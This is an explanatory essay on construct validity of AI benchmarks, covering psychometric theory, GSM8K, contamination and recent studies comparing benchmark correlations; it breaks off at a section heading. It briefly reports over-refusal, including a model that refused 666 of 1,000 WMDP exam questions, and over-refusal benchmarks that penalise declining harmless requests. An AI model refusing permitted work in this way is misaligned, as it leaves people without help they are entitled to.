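# Construct validity of AI benchmarks and the disclosure of evaluation datasets

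## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure a capability?

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule. The rule turns a model's answers into a score, which is used as evidence for a claim about what the model can do or tends to do, such as that it reasons well or treats men and women alike. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score in that way. The term comes from psychology, where people had to justify similar interpretations of intelligence and anxiety tests decades earlier. Disclosure matters because outsiders who have never seen the items can hardly judge whether they fit the claim.

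Benchmarks were originally meant to measure performance on specific tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded AI research for years and found it hard to tell whether any of it was working. In the late 1980s the agency began to set researchers fixed problems, with public data for building a system and unseen data for scoring it. Scoring how well a program reads handwritten digits requires little theory, but theory becomes necessary once people use scores to argue that language models have general capabilities.

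### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is a simple example. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired contractors to write about 8,500 problems and reserved 1,000 of them for testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models that includes GSM8K, gives an example from the training portion: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72. The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve, and a bright middle-school pupil should manage every one.

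Each problem and its answer form an *item*, and the whole set of items is the *evaluation dataset*. The usual scoring rule is exact match, which counts an item as correct if the model's final number equals the one in the answer key, regardless of the working. The score is the percentage of items answered correctly.

The *construct* is the ability or tendency that the score stands for and that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives GSM8K's construct as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, offered its problems as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". Their label is broader, since informal reasoning presumably includes planning a journey or spotting a bad argument, and the problems contain neither. Yet nothing in the thousand test items favours one label over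 the other.

Whether a scoring rule is good also depends on the construct. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some model solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Exact-match scoring counts these solutions as successes, which is right if the construct is getting the correct answer but wrong if it is reasoning.

GSM8K is old for an AI benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) lists it among the foundational benchmarks in a discussion of saturation, which is when a test no longer separates the strongest models from one another. GSM8K is still a good example because its parts are public and easy to follow.

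### Where the idea came from

A model's reasoning ability cannot be measured directly. A researcher could define reasoning as whatever GSM8K measures, which is consistent, but the score would then imply nothing about any other task. Similarly, a psychologist can define hunger as the hours since an animal last ate, but *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that a theorist who studies hunger almost certainly means more than that.

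According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a statistic and checked whether a test's scores correlated with some other measure. This works when a trustworthy other measure exists. Cronbach and Meehl sat on an American Psychological Association committee that had to give advice about psychological tests in general, including personality tests, for which there was often no such measure. The committee needed an account of how to validate a test of something that nobody could observe directly.

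Their answer starts with an invented example. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs nothing more than this correlation. But someone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the correlation, and other interpretations are possible. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The tester needs more evidence to choose between the two. If the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the student is, and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the student's career aims, then ambition begins to look like a poor explanation.

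Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations that a theory predicts around a construct its *nomological network*. Temperature, which has such a network, was first judged by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave steadier readings and yielded more regular laws, and people eventually trusted them over touch. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from the relations in its network, and a claim to have measured it is supported only to the extent that the predicted relations have been observed.

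Two of their conclusions matter especially for AI. The first is that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so a single test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. The second is that a claim of validity remains unsubstantiated until the evidence for it is public, because other scientists must be able to criticise it and propose alternatives.

Four years later, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure honesty or only because they share a format. Agreement therefore has to come from different methods, and a test also has to disagree somewhat with tests of other traits. Their classic example of failure was a test of "social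 intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 but with a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later combined these ideas. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a property of how people interpret and act on a score, rather than of the test itself. On this view, a claim that GSM8K is valid must specify the interpretation or use. The benchmark may be valid for ranking models on short arithmetic problems but not for deciding which model should check a company's accounts. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) also describes validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower.

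He also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he called *construct underrepresentation*, or something unrelated to the construct can affect the scores, which he called *construct-irrelevant variance*. This variance can lower scores, as when a science test is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece. Similarly, an AI model may lose marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format, or gain them because it has seen the question before.

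Some philosophers disagree with Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores rather than to the test itself. They hold what Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores, regardless of how people use them. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible because the correspondence account defines validity, while the interpretive account describes how to argue for it. The interpretive account is more useful to someone reading a benchmark result because it requires a stated claim and evidence for it. But a person who says that a model scored well *because* it reasons is making a causal claim, which also needs evidence.

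### Kinds of validity, and reliability

Psychologists have several names for the evidence that can support an interpretation. Five of them recur in work on AI.

*Content validity* is how well the items cover all the important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

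*Convergent validity* is agreement between a benchmark and other measures of the same construct. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on ASDiv, another set of school word problems. By Campbell and Fiske's standard this would be rather weak support, because both tests consist of short written problems with definite answers. Agreement with teachers' grades of the models' written working would be stronger support.

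A benchmark has *discriminant validity* when it agrees less with measures of different constructs than with measures of the same construct. Bean and colleagues note that commonsense reasoning is difficult to separate from what a model already knows. If a commonsense-reasoning benchmark ranked models in exactly the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, one would suspect that it was measuring general knowledge.

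*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts performance on later tasks or in actual use. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer may care about something a block test predicts without caring whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Similarly, a software company choosing a coding model can rely on artificial puzzles if the scores predict how many of the model's changes its engineers later accept.

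*Ecological validity* is how closely the tasks and conditions of a test resemble the real setting. One benchmark in Bean and colleagues' review has models write database queries from plain-language requests, which people do at work. In another, models must say what the characters in an invented conversation believe, which is not a job people do. A test can predict performance without being realistic, as the block test does, and a lifelike simulation may predict it badly because it omits the one thing that makes the work difficult.

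None of the five is the same as *reliability*, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. If a model had seen all 1,000 GSM8K test problems during training and memorized the answers, it would score 100% every time, but the score would measure recall. The model might well fail if Natalia's 48 friends were changed to 52. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Running the same items a hundred more times shows how stable the score is, but not whether it reflects reasoning.

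The problem in that example is *contamination*, the exposure of a model to test items, or close copies of them, before the test. The risk depends partly on who can see the items. A *public test set* is available to anyone. The benchmark's owner withholds a *private test set* from the public, and usually from model developers as well.

### From a score to a claim about real work

Disputes about benchmarks are often disputes about how far a score reaches. It helps to separate four claims, each of which says more than the one before:

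1. The model solved x% of these items in this set-up.
2. It would solve about x% of similar items.
3. It has the named capability.
4. It will do the related work in practice.

The list adapts one by Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* describes Kane's argument as moving from an observation to a score, then to performance in the test setting generally, then to performance in the real world, and finally to a decision. The AI version adds a separate step for the capability because people so often announce capabilities.

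The claim that a model solved x% of the items depends on a correct answer key and an exact account of the set-up, both of which take work to produce. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve all the GSM8K problems, then fixed or discarded those on which the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller subset, answers still differed on 1.7% of the problems, which they took as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. A one-point difference between two models near the top of the scale could come from those items alone.

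The set-up includes the *harness*, the software that presents items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It may also include a *scaffold*, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps during a task. Set-up choices can change scores substantially. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to write out its solution before the final answer, it solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. A report that gives either figure without the set-up is hard to use.

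**Similar items.** The step from these items to similar ones is a problem in statistics, and Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out conditions that are sufficient for it. The items must be independent of the model, which contamination violates. They must be independent draws from a single population. And there must be enough of them. For a model $f$ and $n$ items, each with a question $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, the error rate that one observes is

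$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where, under exact match, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the conditions hold, $\hat R(f)$ is a good estimate of the error rate that the model would have over the whole population. With 1,000 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

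Strictly, the population for GSM8K is the problems that those contractors would have gone on to write under the same instructions. Cobbe and colleagues told them not to reuse templates and checked the problems for similarity. These precautions matter because a thousand variations on ten templates would carry much less information than a thousand separate problems, yet the formula would give the same narrow confidence interval. The population also excludes geometry, so even a perfect sample from it would contain no geometry problems.

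Testing a model on more items of the same kind can't establish that it has a named capability, such as mathematical reasoning. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are either examined before some future date and found green, or first examined later and blue. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, but the descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. A high score on GSM8K likewise fits "reasons mathematically", "solves short English word problems with four operations", and "completes patterns common in school exercises". All three descriptions imply the same results on the benchmark's thousand items, but they imply different results on an unfamiliar problem.

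The history of GSM8K shows that the worry is practical. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model fine-tuned on their training problems would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, more than seven million times fewer. The paper credits the result partly to good synthetic training data, made with a prompt that supplied a grade-school maths problem and asked for ten similar ones with worked solutions in code.

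The small model's 81.5% on GSM8K does not by itself show whether it learned to reason or only learned to solve GSM8K problems. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, addressed the equivalent question about coached pupils. They considered a test sound if coaching improved a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, and a poor measure of intellect if coaching improved only the score. Answering the question for the model requires knowing how it does on mathematics unlike what it practised. That takes a definition of the capability precise enough to determine which other problems the model should be able to solve, along with convergent and discriminant evidence to rule out more mundane explanations.

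A claim that a model will perform well in practice needs evidence from practice, or at least evidence that benchmark scores have predicted such performance before. The inference is difficult partly because the thing being evaluated changes between the benchmark and practice. Reynolds distinguishes four such things: the model's answers on the benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences once an organisation has adopted a policy. A benchmark records only the model's answers. In legal research, vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues, in a study that Reynolds cites, then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had argued from the tools' design rather than from a benchmark score, but they made the same kind of unsupported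 inference about practice.

Reynolds adds a point that is easy to miss. Even when each inference has good support, the chain may not. In symbols, with $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two adjacent inferences and Warr for "has sufficient support",

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Suppose one study uses a benchmark to show that a model answers questions about legal texts it is given. Another shows that a law firm's staff produce sound memos with a research product built on the model. Both studies concern legal work and both may be excellent, but the second directly supports the firm's use of the product, even without the benchmark. The benchmark score supports that use only if someone shows that it predicts the quality of the staff's memos, for the same system and the same kind of request.

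## How can one test whether a benchmark measures what it claims?

Researchers can test a bias benchmark by running many models on it and on other benchmarks, then checking which scores correlate. If it measures bias, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other bias benchmarks than with scores on mathematics benchmarks. The check is indirect because researchers have no independent way to measure a model's true bias. Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of check for psychological tests in 1959. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to large numbers of AI benchmarks, and some well-known ones have failed.

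### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske arranged their evidence in a table of correlations, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which requires measuring each of several traits by each of several methods. For example, a researcher could test both reasoning and bias with multiple-choice questions and with free answers graded by another model, making four tests. The two reasoning tests should correlate strongly with each other, and so should the two bias tests. A reasoning test and a bias test should correlate less, even when both are multiple-choice. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with its free-answer counterpart, the scores depend more on the format than on the trait.

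With AI models, researchers often compare rankings instead of raw scores. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when one order is no guide to the other. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If two benchmarks rank five models identically except that they swap the top two, the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9.

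Here is an invented case. A researcher has two reasoning benchmarks, R1 and R2, and two bias benchmarks, B1 and B2, and ranks the same models on all four. The ranking on B1 correlates at 0.30 with the ranking on B2, at 0.60 with R1 and at 0.50 with R2. To find out whether B1 has the right label, she takes its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracts its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks, of which there is only one:

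$$\frac{|0.60| + |0.50|}{2} - |0.30| = 0.55 - 0.30 = 0.25.$$

This difference is the *relabelling statistic*. A positive value means that B1 behaves more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. The formula uses the absolute values of the correlations because B1 scores would still carry information about reasoning if good reasoners reliably did worse on it.

The correlation of 0.25 has several possible explanations. B1's questions may be puzzles that happen to mention women and men. B1, R1 and R2 may all be multiple-choice, while B2 isn't. B2 could also be the faulty test, since a low correlation between two tests can't show which one is faulty. Or strong models may do better at most things, and B2 may be an exception that is hard for them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more benchmarks in more formats.

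### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

The textbook way to check a new test is to compare it with one that people already trust. Hardly any AI benchmark is trusted in that way, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks with one another, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on them, including 43 openly released models with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters.

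Existing benchmarks don't test every trait with every method, so the researchers labeled each benchmark by the purpose its creators stated, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do.

The study first excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings meant little, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, which included a set of short reasoning puzzles called bAbI, the ranking depended on whether models answered in the expected format. Models were instructed to answer bAbI items with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-word route such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

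Among the benchmarks compared, capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly. Safety benchmarks often didn't, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content had correlations close to zero or below. Two benchmarks labeled as measuring bias can therefore rank models in unrelated orders, and a developer who reports one might have given a quite different impression by reporting the other.

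The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, correlating too strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities. Leaving aside summarization, two benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no better on average than two with different labels. If that is right, a table with separate columns for reasoning and knowledge may contain the same information twice.

A ranking boils a thousand answers down to one position, and two models can reach the same position by getting different items right. Desai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison answer by answer for the 37 benchmarks that mark each item simply right or wrong. They used *item response theory*, a branch of psychometrics that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form the probability that model $m$ gets item $i$ right is

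$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_m - b_i))},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, or more neutrally its *latent trait*, and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%.

For each pair of benchmarks the researchers fitted this formula twice. One version gave every model a single $\theta$ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate $\theta$ for each. They hid a fifth of the answers from both versions and then had them predict the hidden ones. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin would achieve 0.5. The quantity of interest is the gain from allowing separate traits:

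$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{separate}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shared}}.$$

A value near zero means one ability explains the scores on both benchmarks about as well as two would. The averages below include *over-refusal* benchmarks, which penalize a model for declining harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
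| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate traits for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks helps no more than using separate traits for two reasoning benchmarks. Separate traits raise AUC by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, against 0.012 for capability benchmarks, which again suggests that the safety labels cover a mixture of things. Rank correlation and ΔAUC don't always agree. The rankings from CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing, correlate at 0.57, but the pair's ΔAUC is 0.063. I would rely on the averages and be wary of any single pair.

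A limit on answer length may have made reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. On multiple-choice benchmarks the models could produce only five tokens, a few words at most, so many of them had no room to write out any working. Cobbe and colleagues found with GSM8K that working matters a good deal, so a reasoning test that leaves no room for it may end up closer to a test of knowledge.

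Over-refusal is the best-supported label. People created over-refusal benchmarks because a model could do perfectly on a refusal test by refusing everything. Consistent with this, models that score higher on refusal tend to score lower on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal benchmarks, has relabelling statistics between −0.62 and −0.52 against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, which strongly supports its current label over those three. The check is informative only if some benchmarks can pass it, and this one does. The result doesn't settle whether refusal and over-refusal are two tendencies or opposite measures of one, caution. Caution alone could produce a large ΔAUC, because a formula with one shared trait can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other unless one of the scores is reversed first.

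### BBQ, DecodingTrust-Fair and the effect of format

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a real trait of models, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's gender score correlates more strongly with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores, by 0.72 on average. The scores depend far more on how the benchmark was built than on which group it covers, a pattern Campbell and Fiske warned of.

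The researchers also sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by whether they use multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, or free answers that a language model judges. They then ran a regression to see whether shared scoring format or shared concept better predicts how well two benchmarks agree. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model does the judging, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished.

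I'm less convinced by this than by the gender and race comparison. All the benchmarks in that set that are judged by a language model are refusal benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the judging method from the effect of the topic. Most of the information for separating them must come from the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, part of a suite called SG-Bench. It groups with the other multiple-choice tests rather than the other refusal tests, which is suggestive, but it is only one benchmark. A proper answer would need several concepts, each tested in each format, which is the grid that Campbell and Fiske asked for and that nobody has built.

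The most consequential finding is that BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has a relabelling statistic, from bias to reasoning, of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage gives no hint. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at noticing when a passage lacks the answer. BBQ has a bias score and an accuracy score, and developers usually report accuracy.

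That isn't huge, and BBQ-accuracy may still contain some information about bias. But according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release documents of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who made a model better at logic puzzles without changing how it treats people could expect its reported bias result to improve.

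DecodingTrust-Fair has a different flaw. Its items list a person's attributes, such as age, education, race and gender, and the model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark compares how often the model predicts a high income for different groups, and it scores a smaller gap as fairer. Actual incomes differ between groups, so a model that knows more about the world may show a larger gap and look less fair. In line with this, the benchmark's rankings have a strong negative correlation with rankings on knowledge benchmarks, and the relabelling statistic from bias to knowledge is 0.14, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.24. Whether a fair model ought to use such knowledge is a moral question, and a benchmark that assumes one answer should include an argument for it.

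The evidence for BBQ is somewhat better than for DecodingTrust-Fair, despite the similar numbers. An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had already grouped BBQ with the reasoning tests, which gave the researchers a prediction to check. They picked DecodingTrust-Fair because it stood out in their own table of correlations. Testing the most striking of many correlations on the same data tends to make the result look more certain than it is.

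### Objections to judging benchmarks by correlation

The 53 models are not independent cases. Eight come from Alibaba's Qwen series, and models in the same series share training data and tendencies. Desai and colleagues therefore resample whole model families, of which there are 31, when they compute confidence intervals for their correlations. This widens the intervals to account for similarities within families. It doesn't account for similarities between families, and models from different companies were presumably trained on much of the same internet text.

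To check whether old, weak models might be responsible for the pattern, the researchers split the sample at October 2024 and analysed each half separately. Eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The exception was OR-Bench, whose statistic kept its sign but became too uncertain with half the data. They also replaced the default judge model on four benchmarks, and no result changed by more than 0.06.

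A more serious objection to requiring that a benchmark's parts correlate is that some constructs are composites. Doctors give a newborn an Apgar score by adding up ratings of its pulse, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These five need not correlate, because the score summarises several things that matter rather than measuring one hidden cause. Safety may also be a composite. A model can be good at keeping secrets but bad at refusing to help with burglary, and a safety suite might rightly test both. Requiring the parts to correlate would then push designers to drop tests that the suite needs to be complete.

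Desai and colleagues raise the Apgar example themselves and accept that the parts of a composite measure need not agree. They treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of bad construction. I think this is right, but it limits what a single number can show. If bias is a composite, one bias benchmark covers only part of it, and the report should say which part. One good test could stand in for the rest only if bias is a single trait.

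Who labels the benchmarks also matters. Benchmark creators often describe their concept in a phrase, so Desai and colleagues had to group benchmarks under rather broad headings. Under "unsafe behavior" they put a test of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful for making weapons. I see no reason to expect these two to agree. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with objectively correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, so its low score reflects caution at least as much as ignorance. When two benchmarks under one heading disagree, one may be bad, both may be good tests of different things, or the heading may be poorly chosen.

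The researchers reasonably recommend that benchmark creators write down what their concept includes and excludes, since otherwise nobody can tell a faulty measurement from a difference of opinion about the concept. Correlations alone are therefore not enough to test a benchmark. Somebody also has to read the items, as the researchers did with BBQ, and explain why the numbers come out as they do.

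### General ability, size and separate skills

What if strong models are simply better at nearly everything? Then all capability benchmarks would correlate highly, whatever they measured, and smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge could get lost. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.80 with a knowledge benchmark, and all three correlate at 0.90 with general ability. The first two figures look much the same. But the correlation that remains once general ability is held fixed is

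$$\frac{0.85 - 0.90^2}{1 - 0.90^2} \approx 0.21$$

between the reasoning benchmarks, and about −0.05 between either of them and the knowledge benchmark. So reasoning could be a distinct skill after all, hidden under a much larger one. Desai and colleagues concede that they make no allowance for general ability and leave the correction to future work. Their conclusion about BBQ survives in a weaker form. Perhaps BBQ-accuracy tracks general ability rather than reasoning in particular, but that is still a long way from bias.

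The standard way to pull such influences apart is a *latent factor model*. It treats a model's scores on many benchmarks, $x$, as the product of a few hidden abilities, $f$:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

The table $L$ of *loadings* shows how heavily each benchmark draws on each ability. The error $e$ covers whatever is specific to one benchmark, such as a confusing instruction. If two mathematics benchmarks load on the same ability and a history quiz hardly does, that is both convergent and discriminant evidence. The psychologists Ilić and Gignac fitted this kind of model to the scores of 591 language models. They found that every benchmark loaded on one factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance and which they named "Artificial General Ability".

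*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, offers a more mundane interpretation, in which the factor is mostly a proxy for model size. If children aged five to fifteen take a vocabulary test and run a race, their results will correlate because older children do better at both. A factor analyst who left out age might infer that a general ability explains both results. A language model's parameter count, which its developers choose, similarly raises performance on most tasks. Factor models designed for human adults don't account for this effect.

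Computer scientists' *scaling laws* do account for model size, using it to predict performance. One version, by Ruan and colleagues, first reduces benchmark scores to a few numbers by principal component analysis and then treats these numbers as capabilities. Mathematically, this resembles the factor model with the measurement error $e$ set to zero. If a benchmark's awkward answer format lowers some models' scores, the method therefore has to count the lost marks as a lack of capability. The first component also follows size closely.

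Kearns combines the two approaches. His *structured capabilities model* keeps the equation $x = Lf + e$ but makes the abilities depend partly on size:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ describes how strongly size raises each ability, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of a model's ability that its size doesn't explain. He also replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, borrowing a richer formula from item response theory:

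$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-\alpha(\theta-\beta))}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the item's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and $c$ is the chance of guessing right. With five options, $c$ is 0.2, so even a very weak model's expected score should not fall much below 0.2.

He tried this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, counting objects and spotting sarcasm. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. These three factors make some intuitive sense. One covers counting and simple parsing, another covers sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes, and the last covers keeping track of things over many steps, which only the largest models do well.

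Kearns's own results make me doubt his conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curves but without the size term, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same as with the size term. So the change of curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, and adding size did little. The evidence from prediction is also weak. When Kearns held out one task at a time and predicted how the best models would do on it, the structured model had a lower average error than the principal components, 1.156 against 1.473. But the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from a single task on the order of events.

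A simpler calculation in the thesis is more persuasive. The average correlation between pairs of the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the variation in scores that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains. Part of that might be due to format, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice, which Campbell and Fiske would count as a single method.

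Whether to adjust for model size depends on what one wants to know. If bigger models reason better, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts some of the reasoning. A user who wants a model that can do mathematics has no reason to care whether the skill came from size. But someone who claims that a benchmark measures mathematics in particular has to show that its scores reflect more than model size, so the adjustment is appropriate for testing that claim.

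### When two tests of validity disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. The four he examined include GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work, and a test of multi-step banking tasks. His data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Frontier developers mostly no longer publish parameter counts, so he used release date instead, since newer models tend to be better at most things. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

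His structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. To decide how many factors to keep, he compared the data with random data of the same size. Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, roughly the number of benchmarks' worth of variation it accounts for. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12. The second's was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can reach at that point, so he kept only the first. He also found only one factor after adjusting every score for release date. By this test, there is no separate economic capability.

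If one forces the analysis to produce three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks load mainly on the same one. But a general knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers also loads mainly on that factor, at 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the banking test. A harder set of command-line coding tasks, which Zhu does not class as economic, has a loading of 0.82. If this factor is real, "economic" is probably the wrong name for it.

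The predictive test, by contrast, showed that a single index misses something in the scores. Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factors, which he re-estimated each time so that the held-out results could not influence them. The average already explained 77% of the variance, and the three factors explained 81%. The reduction in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055.

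This result holds for linear prediction methods but reverses for methods based on decision trees, although the trees predict worse overall. It is also less specific to economic benchmarks than it first appears, because the three factors improved prediction of the eight other benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu held out the banking test, the three remaining economic benchmarks were still among the predictors. He notes that he did not run the sharper test of withholding all four at once.

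The results of the two tests may not disagree. The structural test was about whether the economic benchmarks stand apart as a group, while the predictive test was about whether one number is enough to summarize the whole leaderboard, and the answer to both can be no. Zhu also points out that the tests differ greatly in how large an effect must be to be detected. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large before anyone can distinguish it from chance, whereas a small gain in prediction shows up clearly. The structural data can settle little, as his estimate of how much release date matters shows. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of his threshold of 15, but the interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7.

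Still, a claim to have validated a benchmark is incomplete unless it specifies which test the benchmark passed. Zhu suggests that the creators of a new benchmark run both tests. Passing both would be evidence that it measures something new. If it passes only the predictive test, it captures structure that a single index misses, but it shares that structure with other benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that it measures a construct of its own. If it passes neither, it mostly records that newer models are better, and a buyer choosing between two models from the same month would learn little from it, even if it correlates very strongly with other benchmarks.

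Neither test can help much with a benchmark for something that no other benchmark on the leaderboard measures. The other benchmarks will predict its scores badly, but they would predict the scores of a very noisy benchmark badly too. To tell the two apart, one has to compare the scores with something outside the leaderboard, such as expert ratings of the same models' work on real assignments.

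## How often do published benchmarks show that they are valid?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 23 came with a comparison between benchmark results and results from a more realistic setting. Such a comparison might set a model's medical exam score against how well it supports doctors. The reviewers classed about a quarter of the benchmarks as realistic in themselves, but most of the rest had no such comparison.

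A benchmark that has not been tested for validity may still be valid. The review measures how often creators give readers a reason to trust a benchmark, which is easier to count than how often that trust would be justified.

### How the review worked
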